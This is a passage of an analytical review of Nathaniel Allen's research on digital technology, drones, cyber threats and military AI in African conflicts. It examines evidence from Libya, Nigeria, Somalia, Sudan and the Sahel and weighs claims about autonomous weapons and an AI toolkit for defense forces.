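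Foreigners ran much of the campaign, however. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Libya*, from October 2019, reports that the top users of one pro-Haftar hashtag on the day of the attack were in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. Twitter had also removed 271 accounts that a company called DotDev managed from the UAE and Egypt, and 176 of them had posted about Libya. They praised the UAE and accused its rival Qatar of tearing Libya apart. They also often shared posts from an account in the name of Haftar's spokesman, but another of his accounts denounced it as fake, so at least some of the campaign was apparently outside Haftar's control. Twitter gives a limited picture of the campaign, though, because only about 8 percent of Libyans used it, while more than half used Facebook.

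Russia, one of Haftar's several foreign partners, was not loyal either. Greenberg (2019), in *Russia Opens Digital Interference Front in Libya*, calls Russia a major source of disinformation in the Arab world. Haftar had gone to Moscow in 2018 and met Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran both the Wagner mercenary group and Russia's best-known online influence operation. But an operation linked to Wagner promoted more than one potential Libyan leader, according to RNW Media's *The War Beyond Weapons*. Russian operatives also met Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, the former dictator's son.

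The campaigns did not win Tripoli for Haftar. By June 2020 his opponents had pushed his forces out of large parts of western Libya, the Africa Center for Strategic Studies reported at the time. This is consistent with the view that digital tools coerce poorly, but it also makes it harder to say what influence he gained from them. The case for African agency depends on whether Haftar asked for the campaigns, shaped them or could have stopped them. Ethiopia's government chose its suppliers, but in Libya it is much less clear whether Haftar was using his foreign backers or they were using him.

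Allen and La Lime offer the two cases as illustrations, which is fair because neither is a hard test of the theory. Both involve people who obtained digital help. Studying a government that tried and failed to play its suppliers off against each other would show more about the theory's limits.

### The adaptation cycle

In *Digital Technology, Strategic Adaptation, and the Outcomes of Twenty-First Century Armed Conflict*, Allen (2025) uses adaptation cycles to explain why the wars in Ukraine, Nigeria and Somalia dragged on. In each cycle, one side gains from a new technology, the other adjusts, and the advantage shrinks. If digital technology is cheap and available to almost everyone, neither side should be able to keep an advantage from it for long.

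Nigeria is the clearest example. The share of Nigerians with mobile phones rose tenfold between 2004 and 2014, to nearly three-quarters. Boko Haram used phones to plan attacks, set off bombs and coordinate decoy raids. In early 2011 the government made phone registration mandatory, which let the security services use the networks for intelligence. In early 2012 the security services captured several important Boko Haram commanders. The group then attacked the networks of all four major phone companies and damaged 150 masts and base stations.

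In 2013 the army shut down all telecommunications for three months in the states where the insurgency was most active. Boko Haram reportedly carried out far fewer attacks during the shutdown and lost more fighters. It adapted by relying more on face-to-face meetings, satellite phones, and services such as Skype and WhatsApp, and by moving its headquarters to the Sambisa Forest. Allen presents the mast attacks as a response to setbacks that include the shutdown, but he dates them to the year before it, so they can only have been a response to the registration law and the arrests.

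This is a real cycle, but it may not have mattered much to the course of the war. The army also drove Boko Haram out of Maiduguri in 2013, so it is hard to separate the effect of the shutdown from that of the fighting. The offensive also explains the move to the forest more simply. The worst violence came after the shutdown, in 2014 and 2015, and the group lost its territory when four countries' armies fought it. None of the four reasons Allen gave for the decline in 2016 involved phones. Insurgents sometimes destroyed masts to stop villagers from calling for help, and shutting down the network also stops those calls.

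In Ukraine, a Russian cyberattack disabled much of the army's satellite communication at the start of the full-scale invasion in February 2022. Within about a week, Ukraine was deploying Starlink, a private satellite service that is much harder to jam. Russian forces later found ways to jam it, and some of their elite units began using Starlink too. The speed of these changes makes Ukraine the best evidence for the cycle, but Allen attributes the stalemate partly to Russia's advantages in soldiers and munitions.

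Al-Shabaab in Somalia recruited and raised money online and used Twitter to publicize its 2013 attack on a shopping mall in Kenya. Social media companies removed its accounts, and American drone strikes killed many of its leaders, probably with the help of data from their phones and internet use. Al-Shabaab briefly banned the internet in its territory and later returned to social media through outlets that hid their connection to the group. A 2022 investigation found 30 public Facebook pages supporting al-Shabaab or the Islamic State, with nearly 40,000 followers. Allen concludes that it is "impossible to wage modern war effectively without digital technology", though al-Shabaab survived a period with very little of it.

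All three wars were stalemates when Allen wrote, which is a serious problem for the explanation. Without a war that one side won for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether adaptation causes stalemate or long wars give both sides more time to adapt. Allen himself compares the fighting in Ukraine to European wars of the early twentieth century, which had long stalemates without any digital technology.

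Other cases suggest that adaptation doesn't always restore the balance. In *The Digital in War*, their introduction to the series that includes Allen's essay, Feldstein and Ford (2025) credit Ukraine with defeating Russia's Black Sea Fleet using domestically built sea drones. They also describe Myanmar, where rebels built drones from 3D-printed frames and old farm equipment, and the government responded with better drones. That looks like Allen's cycle, except that the government kept its air superiority.

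Libya would have been a useful comparison, and Allen already knew the case. Both sides had foreign drones and online propaganda. The Stanford Internet Observatory described the war as a stalemate in October 2019, but eight months later Haftar was in retreat. Comparing Libya with Nigeria or Somalia could test whether adaptation prevents a breakthrough or whether outside military support matters more. Allen claims only that adaptation may help explain why some wars stalemate, and the three cases are good evidence for the narrower point that digital advantages tend not to last.

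## Surveys of cyber threats, drones and AI, and advice to officials

Allen's surveys cover all of Africa rather than a few wars. They describe cyberattacks, drone purchases, drone strikes and uses of AI in many countries, and usually end with advice to officials.

### Cyber threats

Allen wrote *The downsides of digital revolution* in 2022 with La Lime and the cybersecurity researcher Tomslin Samme-Nlar. It covers four threats: organized crime, sabotage of infrastructure, espionage and surveillance, and innovation in armed conflict.

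Africa had already seen all four. In October 2020, hackers broke into a company that connects Uganda's mobile money services to its banks, and some transfers had to stop. In July 2021, a cyberattack on Transnet, South Africa's state port and rail company, disrupted container traffic at Durban and other ports. The nightly data transfers from the African Union's headquarters to Shanghai are an example of espionage, and the foreign drones in Libya's war are an example of military innovation.

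The categories are useful for teaching, but they overlap. The Transnet attack appears to have been extortion, which makes it organized crime as well as sabotage. A government also can't tell from a list of threats which one deserves the most money. Banks and ministries often hide breaches, so nobody has a reliable count of each kind.

Surveillance is an awkward item on the list because the African governments that Allen advises do a lot of it themselves. This complicates the advice in "African Lessons in Cyber Strategy", an article he wrote the same year with Abdul-Hakeem Ajijola, who has chaired the African Union's group of cybersecurity experts. They argue for national cyber strategies built on trust between sectors. Private companies run most phone networks and payment systems, so a government often learns of an attack only if a company reports it. A bank that expects a fine or a leak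 has good reason to keep quiet. The argument is convincing, but the advice is hardest to follow where governments most need it, because a strategy document won't create much trust in a government that puts spyware on journalists' computers.

### An early view of military AI

In *Artificial intelligence creeps on to the African battlefield*, published by Brookings in February 2022, Allen and Marian Okpali, a researcher at the Africa Center, were fairly skeptical about AI. They counted 14 African countries with AI-driven surveillance or "smart policing" systems, which typically use neural networks to recognize images and other models to make predictions. In Johannesburg, automated license plate readers helped the authorities track organized criminals with suspected ties to the Islamic State. At a national park in Malawi, software looked for patterns that rangers might miss, such as a rise in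 poaching around holidays and government paydays.

Allen and Okpali found little evidence that these systems reduced violence. In Nairobi, where Huawei helped build the surveillance system, the number of crimes had barely changed since the system went online in 2014. This is fair evidence against the claims of companies that sell such systems. It doesn't prove that the cameras had no effect, because Nairobi's population grew over those years and cameras can increase the number of crimes that police record.

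The figure of 14 countries is also becoming outdated. ADF still reported "at least 14" in an article written after May 2024, so the number doesn't show how fast the technology is spreading.

The article also discusses what may have been the first combat use of an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. In March 2020, Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacked supply units of Khalifa Haftar's army that were fleeing Tripoli. According to a UN report, the drones' programming let them attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and munition."

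Other experts call the Kargu-2 a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it crashes into a target, but a loitering munition can also be autonomous. Israel's Harpy, first manufactured in 1989, detects enemy radars by their emissions and homes in on them. If the Kargu-2 counts as an autonomous weapon, the Harpy probably does too, which would mean such weapons have existed for decades. It remains uncertain whether the drones in Libya attacked autonomously, because the UN described what they could do, and an operator may still have been controlling them.

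Allen and Okpali forecast a "steady evolution" in armed conflict rather than a revolution, for several reasons. AI can't settle a land dispute or stop an army from staging a coup. Air power and remote surveillance help most in conventional battles, whereas defeating insurgents takes soldiers who stay in an area and keep order. In countries such as Somalia and South Sudan, fewer than 20 percent of people used the internet, so AI systems had little data about them to analyze.

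The point about data applies to surveillance of phones and internet use but much less to drones, which collect their own pictures. Allen and Okpali did expect armed groups to adopt such technology too. They cited former African service members who thought these groups would eventually attack with swarms of drones.

### Counting drones

Allen published a brief on drones in 2023 and a fuller analysis in April 2025. By then, at least 31 African countries had acquired military drones, and armed groups had used them in nine countries. Türkiye was the largest supplier, with 32 agreements, 28 of them since 2021. One agreement could cover several drones or more than a dozen, so the number of agreements is a poor measure of how many drones each country has.

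Allen used drone-strike data from Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), a group that monitors political violence. ACLED had recorded at least 900 strikes in 15 African countries since the first confirmed one in 2011, with more than 3,000 deaths. In 2024 it recorded 484 strikes, including 264 in Sudan and 145 in the countries of the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. The 2024 strikes caused 1,176 deaths. Allen calls these "casualties" in the text, which would normally include the wounded, but the accompanying chart labels them as deaths.

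About half of the recorded strikes happened in 2024. Those strikes killed about 2.4 people each, compared with roughly 4 per strike in the rest of the period. This may be because more of the newer drones carried small bombs, or because ACLED got better at recording minor attacks. The counts don't show which explanation is right, and Allen notes that they probably underestimate the use of drones.

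They also can't show how drones affected the course of a war, so Allen relies on cases for that. In Libya in 2020, Turkish TB2 drones, together with better air defenses and jamming equipment, helped the government in Tripoli drive Haftar back. But the government was too weak to take the east, where Haftar had drones and foreign backers of his own. In Ethiopia, rebels from Tigray came within 200 kilometers of the capital before the army pushed them back with help from Emirati, Iranian, Turkish and Chinese drones. The rebels had no drones and few air defenses, and they later agreed to disarm. Ethiopia also had Eritrean troops on its side, so drones don't fully explain the outcome.

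Allen found that drones were much less effective against guerrillas. In Somalia, American and Turkish strikes helped the government retake territory, but al-Shabaab dispersed its fighters, moved to places that were harder to watch from the air and returned to hit-and-run attacks. Drones can't occupy a town, and the government didn't have enough soldiers to hold the territory it took. This is close to the 2022 argument about air power and insurgents.

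Other analysts broadly agree. The Modern War Institute's *Drones Aren't the Solution to Africa's Security Crises* concludes that drones have not decisively shifted the balance in any of Africa's long-running conflicts. Allen writes of "decisive territorial shifts" in Libya, Ethiopia and Sudan, but both claims can be true, because an army can retake a city without winning the war. The article gives the same 2024 figures for Sudan and the Sahel as Allen, so it does not independently confirm them. It also reports that greater reliance on drones often goes with greater instability, but this is hard to interpret because governments buy more drones when they are losing. allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing* likewise argues that drones rarely deliver victory, though both sides in Sudan have gained ground with them.

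The death toll in Sudan has kept rising. Schlindwein (2026) reports in *Drohnen in Afrikas Kriegen* that combat drones have killed thousands of civilians there. Allen's April 2025 death toll for the whole continent, which included fighters, was only a little over 3,000.

In Sudan, Allen found that the army had carried out more than 90 percent of recorded drone strikes, but its opponents, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), were catching up. The RSF began attacking the city of El Fasher with groups of drones in September 2024. In March 2025 the army claimed to have shot down more than 100 drones in ten days, and Allen suggests that the RSF may be developing the ability to mass-produce them. The army's claim is limited evidence for this, especially since Allen also describes how foreign suppliers had equipped the RSF.

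### The shift toward armed groups

Allen's view of who benefits from drones has changed. In 2022 he saw armed groups' use of drones in combat as mostly a future risk. By April 2025 he described governments' usual technological advantage as "being increasingly challenged." According to the autumn 2026 summary of his *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars*, accessible drones have given nonstate groups an advantage, and governments will need layered defenses. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies calls the groups' advantage "asymmetric" on its home page.

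Events in the Sahel support this change of view. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate and the main jihadist group there, carried out its first recorded drone attack in September 2023, dropping two homemade bombs on a rival militia in Mali. Neither exploded. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports, using ACLED data, that JNIM had carried out 187 drone attacks by November 2026. Its separatist allies in northern Mali, now called the Azawad Liberation Front, created a drone unit and first used it against Malian and Russian forces in July 2024.

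These numbers are harder to compare than they look, even though they all come from ACLED:

| Attacks counted | Period | Number | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All drone strikes in Africa | 2011 to early 2025 | at least 900 | Allen |
| All drone strikes in Africa | 2024 | 484 | Allen |
| Insurgents in Mali and Burkina Faso | 2023 to early 2026 | at least 69 | ADF |
| JNIM | 2023 to mid-November 2026 | 187 | Corey-Boulet and colleagues |
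| JNIM and the Malian separatists, in four countries | 2023 to mid-November 2026 | 235 | Corey-Boulet and colleagues |
| Islamic State West Africa Province | 2024 to mid-November 2026 | 15 | Corey-Boulet and colleagues |

ADF published its figure of 69 in March 2026. Either insurgents' attacks rose extremely fast over the next eight months, or the older figure was incomplete or already out of date when it was published. Attacks clearly increased, but the two figures are not a sound basis for calculating a growth rate.

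Milnes (2026), in *Ai-enabled purple teaming for counter-drone security in Sahel*, lists armor-piercing warheads, joint drone and ground assaults on fortified airfields, and a swarm of 25 drones among the features of newer attacks. Four armed groups in the region now operate armed drones. Lawfare reports that the Islamic State's Sahel branch used a drone to guide a ground assault in Mali in 2022, then used attack drones in a May 2025 operation in Niger that killed 64 soldiers. According to Noude (2026), in *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones*, JNIM began a September 2026 ambush on a Malian and Russian convoy with drone strikes before its fighters attacked on the ground. Armed groups outside the Sahel can also strike farther than before. NANHRI, a network of African human rights institutions, reports that the M23 rebels struck the airport at Kisangani, in the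 Democratic Republic of the Congo, in February 2026.

A spokesman for one of these groups, a separatist movement, told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians had trained its fighters in a 30-day course in 2023. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups in the Sahel. In allAfrica's *Is Africa Becoming a New Arena for Adaptive Drone Warfare?* (2026), Karen Allen, the former BBC correspondent, argues that Ukrainian technology and expertise could alter the balance between states and armed groups.

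The size of the armed groups' advantage is less clear. Drones can help insurgents more than they help governments without making the insurgents stronger overall. A drone that costs a few hundred dollars can threaten aircraft and fuel depots worth millions, so the groups have gained a lot for little money. But the separatists and JNIM attacked together in April 2026, when the separatists said they had retaken the city of Kidal. Their alliance may have mattered as much as the drones.

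Governments are also responding, as Allen's idea of adaptation cycles would predict. In *Russia’s Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase*, Lewis (2026) reports that Russian forces in Mali have introduced the Lancet, a one-way attack drone, and that the pace of air and drone strikes there has more than doubled since April. Recorded deaths from those strikes rose by nearly 150 percent. These figures measure the government's and the Russians' effort but don't show whether they have regained any ground.

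Allen's advice has changed less than the diagnosis. The April 2025 analysis already recommended radar and acoustic sensors to detect drones, jamming to cut their signals, and nets or interceptors to stop them physically. Using several together makes sense because each can fail. For example, some groups in the Sahel now fly drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which makes radio jamming useless. Defense is expensive because a government has to protect every airfield, depot and convoy, while an attacker has to find only one that is poorly defended.

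### Remote control and AI

Very little of this record appears to involve AI. Most of the attacks in the Sahel used small commercial drones flown by people. The pilot of a first-person-view drone watches live video from the drone's camera and steers it into the target. The fiber-optic cable carries the pilot's commands, keeping a human in control where jamming would cut a radio link.

Remote control can be mistaken for autonomy. A Ukrainian operator told CNN that he coordinates the Malian separatists' operations remotely, according to allAfrica's *Who Wins From Ukraine's Drones in Mali?* (2026), so a person is still making the decisions. The word "swarm" can also be confusing. Strictly, it means drones that use software to coordinate with each other, but people also use it for many drones that arrive together, each with its own pilot. The reports of swarms in Sudan and the Sahel don't establish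 which kind they were.

Allen doesn't always distinguish carefully between autonomy and remote control. The April 2025 analysis announces "a new age of autonomous warfare", but most of the attacks it describes could just as well have been remotely controlled.

The 2022 forecast has therefore proved quite accurate about AI in African combat, but less so about drones. Allen and Okpali doubted that air power would help governments much against insurgents, and that still seems right. They paid less attention to the benefits of cheap air power for insurgents, who needed only a commercial drone, a bomb and a trained pilot.

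In March 2026, ADF asked Allen whether armed groups might soon use autonomous weapons, and he said, "I wouldn't rule it out." He explained that it isn't very complicated to modify a commercial drone so that its camera acquires a target and the drone flies into it without human guidance. Such a drone is an autonomous weapon if its software picks the target, but if the software only steers the last stretch towards a target that a person picked, a human has still made the decision. The two kinds of strike would look almost the same in a video, and a count of drone strikes would include both.

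Allen thought the most immediate risk from AI was "social engineering", in which generative AI helps to deceive people and spread false information.

### The AI toolkit

*Artificial Intelligence for Africa's Defense Forces*, a 76-page toolkit published on February 27, 2026, is the largest piece of advice in Allen's work on technology. Allen led the collective effort to produce it. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies held a webinar series on AI strategy from February to April 2025, and in April it brought 15 representatives from 13 African countries to Washington for a workshop. Their discussions shaped the toolkit. Allen told ADF that many AI policies and toolkits for defense existed worldwide but none was exclusively about Africa.

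According to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, the toolkit's five parts cover why to adopt AI, where armed forces can apply it, how to manage it, how to adapt it to African conditions, and how to write a strategy. This order is sensible because a defense ministry should know what problem it has before it writes a strategy or buys anything. Allen and Okpali had warned in 2022 that African states might invest too much in AI and neglect its risks.

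The part on management describes how officials define an objective, develop the software, deploy it, maintain it and retire it when it no longer does its job. The last step is a safeguard, because armies can easily keep an expensive system running after it has stopped being useful. The toolkit also includes risk-management tools and resources on the ethical use of AI. Allen wanted it to be useful to presidents, defense chiefs and mid-level staff.

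It has more than 20 case studies. Morocco uses AI to predict when its drones need maintenance. Zambia uses it to search data from ports of entry and tollbooths for signs of human trafficking. Mauritania has a national AI strategy that focuses specifically on defense. None of these three examples is about combat. On its technology program page, however, the Africa Center for Strategic Studies says African forces "must" adopt and build modern defense technologies to meet their most critical security challenges. The Center is more confident there than Allen and Okpali were in 2022, when they doubted that AI would do much to reduce armed conflict.

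Human control matters most when AI helps choose what to attack. ADF's *Analysts Weigh Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Purposes* (2025) lists lack of human control, cyberattacks and biased data among the main dangers. It also reports that Beacon Consulting, a Nigerian risk company, documented 18 mistaken drone strikes by Nigeria's military. People presumably approved those strikes, so human control is not enough if the information is wrong. AI could make this worse by suggesting targets faster than anyone can check them. The practical questions for an army are who must approve a strike, what that person must verify, and how long they have to do it.

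Allen's public comments on autonomous weapons are mainly about armed groups. A toolkit for defense ministries can't do much about these groups, because an organization like JNIM will not follow a ministry's rules on human control. Governments can limit their own weapons, but to counter insurgents' weapons, they have to rely on drone defenses and on making parts and expertise harder to get.

There is little evidence that anyone uses the toolkit. Small Wars Journal, an online military publication, reposted the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' announcement within a week, but this shows only that the toolkit was noticed. Kenya's armed forces have introduced an AI training course, which Digital Watch's *Kenya Defence Forces expands AI capacity-building efforts through new training course* describes as part of their own digital strategy. The course is evidence of demand for this kind of teaching,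 but not of the toolkit's influence. Better evidence would be a ministry citing the toolkit in its strategy or cancelling a purchase after working through it.

Even wide use wouldn't prove the advice is good. The case studies were chosen to illustrate what AI can do, so they are likely to make it look useful. Zambia's system may find traffickers whom officials would have missed, or it may produce a lot of false alarms. To find out, someone would have to compare results before and after Zambia introduced it, as Allen and Okpali tried to do with crime in Nairobi.
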